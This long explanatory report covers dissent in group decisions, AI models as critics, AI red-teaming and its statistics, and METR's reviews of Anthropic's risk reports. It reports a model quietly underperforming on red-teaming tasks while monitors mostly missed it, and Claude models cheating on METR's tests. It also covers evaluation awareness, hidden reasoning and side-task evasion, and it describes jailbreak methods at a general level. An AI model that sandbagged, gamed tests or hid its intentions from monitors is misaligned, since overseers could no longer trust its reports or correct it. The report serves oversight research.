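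It is also unclear how much disagreement a group needs. In the 2006 experiment, groups with one dissenter against two did as well as groups whose three members all preferred different candidates. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, groups with a lone dissenter found the right answer only 5% of the time, while groups with three different favourites found it half the time, but those three favourites always included the right answer.

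None of the groups choosing a pilot had a devil's advocate, so the experiment compares real disagreement only with agreement. An appointed critic might also have kept people talking for another ten minutes.

More discussion may not be enough to improve a decision. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, taught groups about the usual mistakes and demonstrated them with an exercise. The trained groups discussed more information but did not make better decisions. Real disagreement improved decisions among groups that had no training. It made members argue harder for their own preferences, but they also judged what they heard more fairly. The quality of the decision depended on how individuals judged the information.

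That partly supports Nemeth, because it suggests a real dissenter changes how people weigh a fact as well as whether they hear it. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues traced most of the benefit to longer and fuller discussion, which an appointed critic could more easily bring about.

Klocke also lists some simpler measures that require no critic and have improved decisions in other experiments. One was to tell everyone who the expert on each topic was. Another was to have the group rank all the options instead of picking one, although this worked only when people met face to face. A third was to have the group first discuss a proposal that almost everyone disliked, which got them into the habit of being critical.

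The experimenters found dissenters by asking people for their views before the meeting, and a company can do the same. In a pretest, 11% of students given partial information preferred the best pilot. At that rate, if people's views are independent, asking three people gives a 30% chance of finding at least one who is right, and asking ten gives a 69% chance. The company can then invite the dissenters to the meeting, though it still won't know which of them to believe.

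### The evidence for appointed critics

When nobody disagrees, or nobody will admit to it, the company has to choose between an appointed critic and no critic, and the evidence favours appointing one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues call this sort of dissent artificial, but they cite reviews by Schwenk in 1990 and Katzenstein in 1996 as showing that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. Schwenk's meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments, found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear.

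In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, in which critics build a full counter-plan, with groups that tried to reach a consensus. Groups using either technique made better recommendations and based them on better assumptions. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

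Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite for assumptions. They gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to write their plans. The study had too few groups to justify preferring one technique to the other.

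These techniques may work for reasons that have little to do with dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the techniques also give the discussion a structure, which alone could improve a decision. A psychologist would want to know whether the dissent or the structure helps, but the difference may not matter to a chief executive with a release date next month.

The most relevant experiment in favour of appointed critics is *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013). It used a hidden profile, a problem in which the relevant facts are scattered among team members, to compare teams that had a devil's advocate with teams that discussed the problem freely. The teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions, so a critic who is only playing a part can apparently help people put scattered facts together. But those teams also had more personal conflict, which could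 make a good decision harder to carry out.

Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit of a devil's advocate may shrink when the best option is harder to find. They recommend the technique only for teams that already know how to argue constructively, but those teams probably need it least.

An organisation may not have to choose between real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested the two separately and together. Three-person groups made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options, and the experimenters measured escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep backing a losing course. Escalation fell in groups whose members really disagreed and also used a devil's advocate.

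Perhaps the real dissenter supplies a serious argument and the procedure makes the others listen to it. The AI company could try this by giving someone else the official role of critic and letting the biologist speak for herself, since Nemeth and colleagues found that even a sincere critic had less effect when appointed. Less escalation is not always better, because an option that has lost money so far may still be the best one available.

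### From the laboratory to a release decision

The students choosing a pilot had only a chance to win a music voucher at stake. They also knew that a correct answer existed and that their group had all the facts needed to find it. The AI company's staff know neither of these things, and the most important fact may be one that nobody has, such as how much help experienced users could get from the model.

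The 2002 experiment with employees and managers suggests that the effects of real disagreement are not limited to students. But the experimenters put them in new groups, without the bosses and old quarrels of a real team. With millions of dollars at stake, people would probably read an objection more carefully than a student playing an airline manager would, but they would also have more reason to hope it was wrong. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

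Participants in a laboratory also risk nothing by disagreeing. A student who prefers candidate C doesn't have to worry about her next appraisal, as the junior analyst who doubts the trial does. The experiments therefore make genuine dissent look easier to get than it is, and they leave out the main advantage of appointing a critic, which is that the role gives the critic an excuse to speak.

These experiments probably also underestimate how useful appointed critics can be. In the experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, the devil's advocate was one of the three group members, whereas a reviewer who follows the methods in the military handbooks may have two weeks, the raw trial data and a chance to question the people who ran the trial.

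Nemeth herself thinks serious preparation makes a difference. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff decide to buy a stock and then spend several days writing a multi-page memo on why the decision is wrong. They have to defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter. She may well be right, since someone who spends days building a case has time to find new evidence and may come to believe the case. But this is only one example, and nobody ran a comparison.

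### Whether an AI model can be the critic

An AI model can write objections in seconds without risking a career. By Nemeth's account, it should still be a weak critic, because everyone in the room knows it would argue for the plan just as readily if asked.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with an AI critic and 48 Korean participants in online groups of four. Each group had three "seniors", whose briefing favoured stability, and one "junior", whose briefing favoured ambitious choices. The seniors could decide whether the junior received a quarter of the full payment, which gave the junior a reason to go along with them, though everyone was paid in full in the end. Each group completed one task on its own and one in which OpenAI's GPT-4o added a counterargument after about every eight messages.

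People were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when the model took part, and the juniors gained most. Their reported workload rose only slightly. But satisfaction is a poor guide to quality, since the consensus groups in the 1986 experiment were the most satisfied and made the worst recommendations. Lee and colleagues' experiment could not show whether decisions improved, because its tasks, such as choosing whom to promote, involved trade-offs between safe and ambitious options and had no right answer. It does suggest that a model could make things easier for the junior analyst by raising an objection before she has to.

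A critic also needs to recognise a bad plan. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They used a model to write 135 proposals and had ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, score them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The experimenters kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher had scored one at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident.

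That left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched these choices 60% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, 60% is not far above guessing. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if each had chosen independently of the researchers and the other models, the best would have been expected to score about 60% by luck. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which is harder to explain by chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

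Some of the models' mistakes would matter in a plan review. Reversing the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A reviewer with this habit would check whether the release plan did what the chief executive had asked, even though the request itself may have been wrong.

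The human figure also needs caution. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of their peers only 53% of the time, and discussion alone did not raise this. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that people held with strong confidence after arguing with a colleague. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. A reader calculated that each researcher had spent about ten minutes on a proposal, a short time to judge months of work. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts and cannot show who was right.

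A model can still help in a plan review by listing possible faults and proposing a test for each, while people decide which faults would change the decision. An objection that leads someone to the three novices in the trial data is useful even if the model's overall opinion of the plan is worth little.

### An experiment with real plans

To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to separate the critic's belief from the critic's appointment, in an organisation making real decisions. A large bank or government department could do this because it approves hundreds of plans a year. Before each meeting, staff would read the plan and say privately whether they thought it was sound. When opinions differed, the experimenters would choose one of these arrangements at random:

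- The meeting has no critic, and staff who doubt the plan do not attend.
- The appointed critic privately thinks the plan is sound.
- The appointed critic privately thinks the plan is flawed.
- Someone who thinks the plan is flawed attends and speaks for himself or herself, with no appointment.

All the critics would get the same documents and the same three days to prepare. An AI model could be a fifth arrangement.

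The experimenters would also need to know which plans were faulty. Airports test their security staff by adding images of weapons to real scans of luggage. Similarly, the experimenters could alter an assumption that a plan depends on, doing this to some of the plans before anyone read them, and tell the committee after the meeting but before anyone acted. The committee would think it was making a real decision, and the experimenters would know whether it had found the fault. They would also record how often each kind of critic talked a committee out of an unaltered plan, and whether committees that missed a fault were more confident after the meeting than before it.

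Suppose committees find 40% of the planted faults with an appointed critic and 60% with a genuine dissenter. The experiment would need about 100 altered plans for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few organisations could test that many plans alone, but several could pool their results.

If appointed critics who doubted the plan found more faults than appointed critics who supported it, sincerity would matter. If doubters found even more when they spoke for themselves, appointing them would be making them less effective, and organisations should focus on finding and protecting dissenters. If it made no difference who spoke, a company could appoint anyone available.

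## Testing the AI system and testing the plan

The AI company's biologist and its head of sales could argue for a month about whether practised users can get dangerous help from the model. A tester settles the question if they get that help in an afternoon and write down how they did it. It doesn't matter whether the tester is sincere or was appointed to object, because the head of sales can type in the same words and read the answer.

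The safety research group FAR.AI gave an example in *Security Stress Test* (2026), which examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI tried a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that had been public since the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without any change. A critic reading the release plan could have asked whether anyone had checked the old jailbreaks, but would have had to trust the answer.

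One confirmed success is stronger evidence about whether a model can do something at all than any number of tests that find nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for a rare dangerous output. If a testing method reports such an output by mistake one time in a hundred, a confirmed report makes the odds that the model can produce it about a hundred times higher. Finding nothing barely changes the odds, because testing would probably miss a rare output even if the model could produce it.

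### How a model red-teaming exercise runs

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe a typical exercise. The organisers gather testers, give them access to the system and ask them to bring out undesirable behaviour. The organisers then analyse the results so that developers can fix the model and test later ones.

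The organisers first have to decide what counts as undesirable. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) points out that a chatbot can seem free of discrimination just because nobody asked the testers to look for it. Cybersecurity is harder because the same program can protect a network or break into one, and most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) therefore scores what the user asked for separately from what the model supplied, and also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. It calls for testers to use the model as attackers do, as an agent that writes and runs code, and for security experts to judge whether the result is dangerous. On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, produced a violation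 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%.

The testers may be employees, contractors, subject experts or members of the public working for a reward. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. A universal jailbreak is one that consistently gets past the safeguards on many topics.

Software can make far more attempts than people can. A program writes and varies harmful requests, and other AI models judge the replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, and three judge models voted on each apparent success. Most attacks failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked. However, an automated tester may perform below its ability.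 Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on red-teaming tasks, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

Somebody then has to rate how serious each finding is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating combines four scores:

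- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do rates 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. To rate a jailbreak, a tester therefore needs to know what attackers can already do as well as what the model replied.

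Finally, engineers retrain the model, add a filter or restrict who can use it, and the testers try the attack again. They should also try variations, in case the engineers blocked only the original wording. They should include harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would withstand every attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that measures both refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. Fixes often improve one and worsen the other. Anthropic set Claude Fable 5's filters to block some harmless security questions so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

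### Comparing attacks on a model with reviews of a plan

A plan review of the same release would use different people and produce a different kind of result.

| | Model red-teaming | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| What people examine | The model and its safeguards | The assumptions and reasoning behind the decision |
| What counts as a finding | Behaviour that breaks a rule agreed beforehand | A doubtful assumption whose failure would change the decision |
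| How they measure it | Attack success rate, or the cost of a reliable attack | Issues ranked by severity |
| Whether others can repeat it | Yes, with the same model, settings and prompts | Only partly, since a second team may notice different faults |
| Who can fix it | Usually engineers | Usually whoever owns the decision |
| When to stop | After a set number of attempts or a set budget | When no open question would change the decision |

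An attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is easy to misread, even though it looks more scientific than a ranked list of issues. The same model can have a low rate for one attempt and a high rate for many. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% in one attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made fifty would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

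Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that mean different things. They would accept a comparison only if the rates estimate comparable quantities, the attackers and their resources are specified, and the method of judging success is valid. A precise definition isn't enough, because researchers could count every reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, measure this perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

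Such differences explain some apparently contradictory results. FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5's safeguards had held, while 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, claimed to know eleven ways past them. Both could be right, because FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while 0DIN counted jailbreaks that worked.

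Ranking issues by severity is more subjective for a plan than for an AI system. One reviewer may rank an issue first and another last, and the company may not find out who was right even after carrying out the plan. The findings are also harder to act on. An engineer can often block a jailbreak without asking anyone, but if a release rests on a false assumption, only the chief executive can change the plan, and the change will probably have drawbacks. A company may well prefer hearing about jailbreaks to hearing about flaws in its plan.

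### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company's testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help, and every attempt fails. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If all n attempts fail, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations.

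At a 1% success rate, a million such attempts on the released model would produce 10,000 successes. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts without a success are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to ten successes in a million would take about 300,000 attempts without a success. The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates it separately for harmful replies alone, for harmful replies plus other failures to refuse, and for all of these plus gibberish.

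Three hundred attempts may also provide less evidence than 300 independent attempts would. If the testers wrote twelve requests and reworded each one to make 25 versions, a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With a correlation of 0.1 between versions, the correction that Kaur uses divides 300 by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, which gives the equivalent of about 88 independent attempts and raises the bound to roughly 3.4%. Kaur also counts a hundred messages from an expert as one attempt if the expert bases each message on the last reply.

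The formula fails more badly against real attackers, because it assumes that future attempts will be like the tested ones. Suppose one way of asking in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. Three hundred random attempts would miss it 97% of the time. Once somebody finds it and posts it online, other attackers can copy it, and their success rate may jump from almost zero to nearly 100%. Kaur shows that a test with no failures can't establish an upper limit on harm in use unless the company can argue that its test requests resemble the real ones. Outsiders who review a company's risk report may challenge that argument.

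Better testers can help more than extra attempts. Suppose a skilled team breaks a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the company thinks its model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, and the team fails to break it, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. Now suppose the company uses a fixed list of prompts instead, and the dangerous model gives a harmful reply once in a thousand prompts and the acceptable one half as often. Kaur calculates that the company would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful replies to get as much evidence.

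To know its testers are this good, the company has to try them on a model it knows is dangerous. Kaur says AI developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that safeguard tests might always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

A plan review has no sample size n to put into the formula. The company will release this model once, and nobody can list all the plan's possible flaws and draw 300 at random. If six reviewers spend two weeks on the plan and find nothing serious, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to notice a serious fault. The company can estimate that only by planting faults in other plans or tracking its reviewers' record over many years.

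The company can roughly estimate how many faults it has missed by using two reviewers who do not talk to each other. If one finds eight faults, the other finds six, and four are the same, the standard method for estimating the number of fish in a lake gives 8 × 6 / 4, or twelve faults in total. The reviewers have found ten between them, so about two remain. But the method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Reviewers with similar training tend to find the same obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low.

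### Whether red-teaming has become too narrow

Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI companies for testing only finished models, and want to bring back the older questions of whether and how to build something. They call this "macro-level" red-teaming and apply it at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Attacks on the model would continue as "micro-level" work, and each level would inform the other. If reviewers learn that customers will connect the model to software for designing proteins, the testers should attack it with that software connected. If the testers find a weakness that engineers cannot fix, the reviewers should reconsider whether to release the model.

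Their proposal is sensible, but they offer no evidence that projects reviewed this way fail less often, and they admit that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. A team that has to question everything from the training data to the deletion of old files may also examine each part only superficially.

There is better evidence that testing comes late. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did, managed or worked closely with red-teaming of generative AI. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a finding that calls the basic design into question means expensive rework and a missed release date. In one exercise, a boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win.

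Some of the interviews also suggest that a reproducible failure may not settle a dispute. One team testing weather-forecasting software found a way to pause the sensors that fed the AI system, and the defenders couldn't fix the problem. Nobody seems to have doubted that the failure was real, but leaders responded by ordering the team to stop the attacks.

Elsewhere, the test was too narrow to find much. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. An engineer at an online shop said the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". The study by Ren and colleagues shows that managers can make a technical test nearly as performative as a meeting. It cannot establish how common such practices are, because the researchers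 recruited partly through participants' own contacts and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience.

CSET is more concerned about how people interpret the results. Its analysis, which followed a workshop in December 2024, concludes that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but cannot guarantee that it has none. A result describes one version of a model under particular conditions, yet people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. CSET also warns against testing a model in isolation, because how much it helps a hacker depends partly on the network under attack, which testers cannot assess from the model alone.

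These are good reasons to do other things as well, but weak reasons to make the tests broader. A test can answer a narrow question. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A customer choosing between the models can use that result. If FAR.AI had tried to measure each model's whole effect on society, it would probably still be trying to agree on definitions.

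Kaur's figures support narrow tests too, at least for common harms. If a model might give harmful replies either 1% of the time or half as often, 520 prompts without a harmful reply shift the odds nearly fourteenfold towards the lower rate. If the choice is between one reply in 10,000 and half that, the same result shifts the odds by less than 3%. A company can therefore test thoroughly for crude insults and still know very little about rare cases of help with weapons. Someone has to work out which of these harms the release depends on, because the test results don't show that.

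### One release examined both ways

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to SecurityWeek, the model passed requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, and Anthropic said that extensive internal and external red-teaming had ensured that nobody could easily jailbreak it. Somebody soon claimed to have jailbroken it, which Anthropic disputed. That Friday, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Anthropic then suspended both models for all users.

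Officials believed there was a way past the model's safeguards. IT Brief UK reports that Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and concluded that it exposed a few simple, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The two sides still disagreed about whether the technique was a reason to withdraw the model.

Only testing could have found the jailbreak, because a reviewer cannot tell from a release plan which words will get past a filter. But a reviewer could have predicted that someone would find one. Constellation Research's *Anthropic shuts down Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's statement that "perfect jailbreak resistance does not appear to be possible today". A plan for releasing the model therefore had to cover what would happen after a jailbreak was found.

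Testing would probably have missed a mistaken threat model, the account of who might attack, how and why. Anthropic stressed that its testers had found no universal jailbreak, but testers looking for universal jailbreaks may never learn that a narrow one could do serious damage. A plan reviewer would object that a criminal who wants to break into one hospital doesn't need a method that works on anything else. Anthropic partly accepted this point in its later severity scale, which allows a higher rating for a single very dangerous output even if the technique behind it is narrow. The reviewer could still be wrong about this release, since by Anthropic's account the technique gave attackers nothing new.

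Testers could attack a model any number of times without discovering that the launch plan has no rule for when to suspend it. Before launch, a reviewer could have asked what evidence would make Anthropic suspend the model, who would decide and how quickly, and whether the company could cut off some users without cutting off everyone. Anthropic may have had private answers, but if so, they did not prevent a dispute with the government in the first week.

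Testing could also have missed a badly worded threshold. Whether anyone can "easily" jailbreak a model depends on the attacker's skill, the time available and what the attacker gets out of it, so two honest testers could watch the same attack and report opposite results. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it acknowledged that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. A plan reviewer could have asked for a more specific threshold, such as "We will suspend access if anyone shows us a level 3 jailbreak that we cannot block within 48 hours". Testers would then have known what to look for, and Anthropic and the government would have had less to argue about when someone found a jailbreak.

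## Outside reviewers of AI companies' safety arguments

Someone who reads only published documents can't tell whether Anthropic had a private rule for suspending Fable 5 or no rule at all. Many other questions in a plan review can't be settled from published documents either, because the answers are in unpublished test results or known only to a few employees. Some people therefore think outside review works best when the reviewer sees the internal evidence and has to judge each of the company's claims in writing. Access lets the reviewer check what the company left out, and judging the claims one by one makes it harder for either side to settle for a general feeling that the plan is sound.

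The longest record of this approach comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Since 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company explains how much danger it thinks its models pose and why. METR accepted that the risk was low in all five reviews below, but it became more critical of Anthropic's arguments over time.

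| Published | Danger under review | What METR could examine | METR's view of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one staff interview | Mostly sound, overconfident in places |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Several weak claims |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Survey questions and other internal material | Inadequate to support the conclusion |
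| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in the models of July 2026 | The internal version of the risk report only | Far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026 | The same models automating research | Extensive internal data | Understated how fast AI was speeding up research |

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Sabotage here means misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

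### How METR takes a report apart

The reviewers start by splitting the report into claims they can judge one at a time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers sixteen. Three are overall conclusions, for example that releasing Claude Opus 4 adds very little to the risk of catastrophe. Ten concern ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. The other three are general reasons for reassurance: Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

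METR rates the reasoning and the information behind each claim separately, then says whether it agrees with the claim. Suppose the AI company with the novice trial asks METR to review its release plan. If the company doesn't say how long it trained the novices, the information is inadequate, but the company can fix that by adding a sentence. If it says the novices had twenty minutes' training and concludes from their results that practised users will get no help either, the information is adequate but the reasoning is bad, and the company has to run another test or claim less.

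METR also grades each issue by its effect on the main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's opinion, does not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. METR graded no issue as critical in its first three reviews, but this does not show that the companies argued well. A company that argues badly for a true conclusion may never receive a critical grade, because the scale measures only damage to the conclusion.

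Some of the assumptions behind a risk report never appear in it. METR therefore sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing for its own assessment. It asked the company whether it could confirm each one, with a short explanation. Among other things, METR wanted to know that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken the skills its safety policy measures.
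- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training.
- METR knew about any tools or settings that made the model much more capable.
- Researchers were not holding back anything else they considered essential to judging how dangerous the model could be.

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong would have a chance to object. It also got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication METR had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check because, if one in ten knowledgeable employees would recognise a false answer, it has only a 10% chance of reaching one of them. METR would need 22 interviews for a 90%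 chance.

The written questions achieved more. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning is then weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but a general question about whether the report was sound would probably not have exposed it.

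METR had no direct way to verify some of Anthropic's answers, such as its estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train newer models.

A company's answers can also affect how much reviewers trust the rest of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined an argument about a later model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

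### From 23 issues to 12

METR began the pilot review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The total fell from 23 to 12, but some issues in the published version were new, so more than 11 of the draft's issues must have been removed. Anthropic also addressed points that METR had raised only in conversation or in other written messages.

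This is good evidence that the criticism improved the report, but not that the models became safer. A company can remove an issue by running a new analysis, supplying a missing fact or making a weaker claim, and the totals don't show which it did. The totals also depend on how METR divides its objections, since two related complaints could count as one issue or two.

No decision depended on the pilot because, according to Anthropic (2025), Opus 4 had not reached the capability level at which the company's safety policy would require such a report. By a strict definition, that makes the review performative. It was still worth holding as a rehearsal, because the company and its reviewers could learn how to conduct such reviews before a launch depended on the outcome.

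A reader who sees only the final review may overestimate how well the company argued before anyone challenged it. In 2026 METR started publishing its reviews in two versions, one of the company's original report and one of the revised report, and it recommends reading the earlier version (METR 2026). The two March versions differ by two significant issues, six minor ones and one that Anthropic had already answered privately. METR lists them all, so readers can judge how much the changes mattered. One of the significant issues was METR's complaint that Anthropic never stated in testable form what skills a model would need for sabotage.

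Other issues are harder to fix by rewriting. In the pilot, METR thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing out its reasoning about them. It also thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. This was METR's main reason for doubting the tests of Opus 4.6 the following March.

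By then METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, which measured how long a task each model could complete. It had caught the previous model cheating in 5, though it had not looked for cheating in the same way both times. METR took this and other fairly mild misbehaviour as a sign that Anthropic's assessment might be missing more.

### The company's own critics

Anthropic also had people inside the company challenge the pilot report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) credits the internal review to Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The team had access to all the information that the report's writers had, checked the facts, and did its own analysis of many of the results.

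Bowman explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal review team and METR both agreed with the report's conclusion, but the internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some of the details. Both also doubted parts of the argument and evidence. The team that wrote the report largely accepted both critiques, though not every concern, and thought that more time and discussion would have settled some of the disagreements.

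The agreement between the two reviews counts for less than two independent confirmations would, because both teams worked largely from evidence that Anthropic had collected, and METR read a draft of the internal review near the start of its own work. If the two teams' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their reviews together would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones under the formula for pooled estimates.

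Each team probably still had something to add. The stress-testing team presumably knew more about how Anthropic trains and monitors its models. METR had its own measurements of what Claude models can do, and its staff did not depend on Anthropic for their performance reviews. Anthropic could have learned more by keeping the teams apart until both had written down their objections. It could then have used the overlap between their lists to estimate roughly how many faults both had missed.

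### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's method is easiest to follow in its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covers the risk that AI will automate research, including AI research. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate research in any key field, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now.

Anthropic had few tests left that could support this, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the results to show the limits of its abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees instead. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer, three said it was likely, and two said it was already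 possible. Anthropic contacted the last five, and then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would tick the same box. If all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40%, which few people would call very low, the survey would still have shown that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an answer for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

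METR also objected that Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of them may well have misread the question, as Anthropic believed, but some of the other eleven may have misread it too. If only the worrying answers are rechecked, the corrections all go in one direction. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

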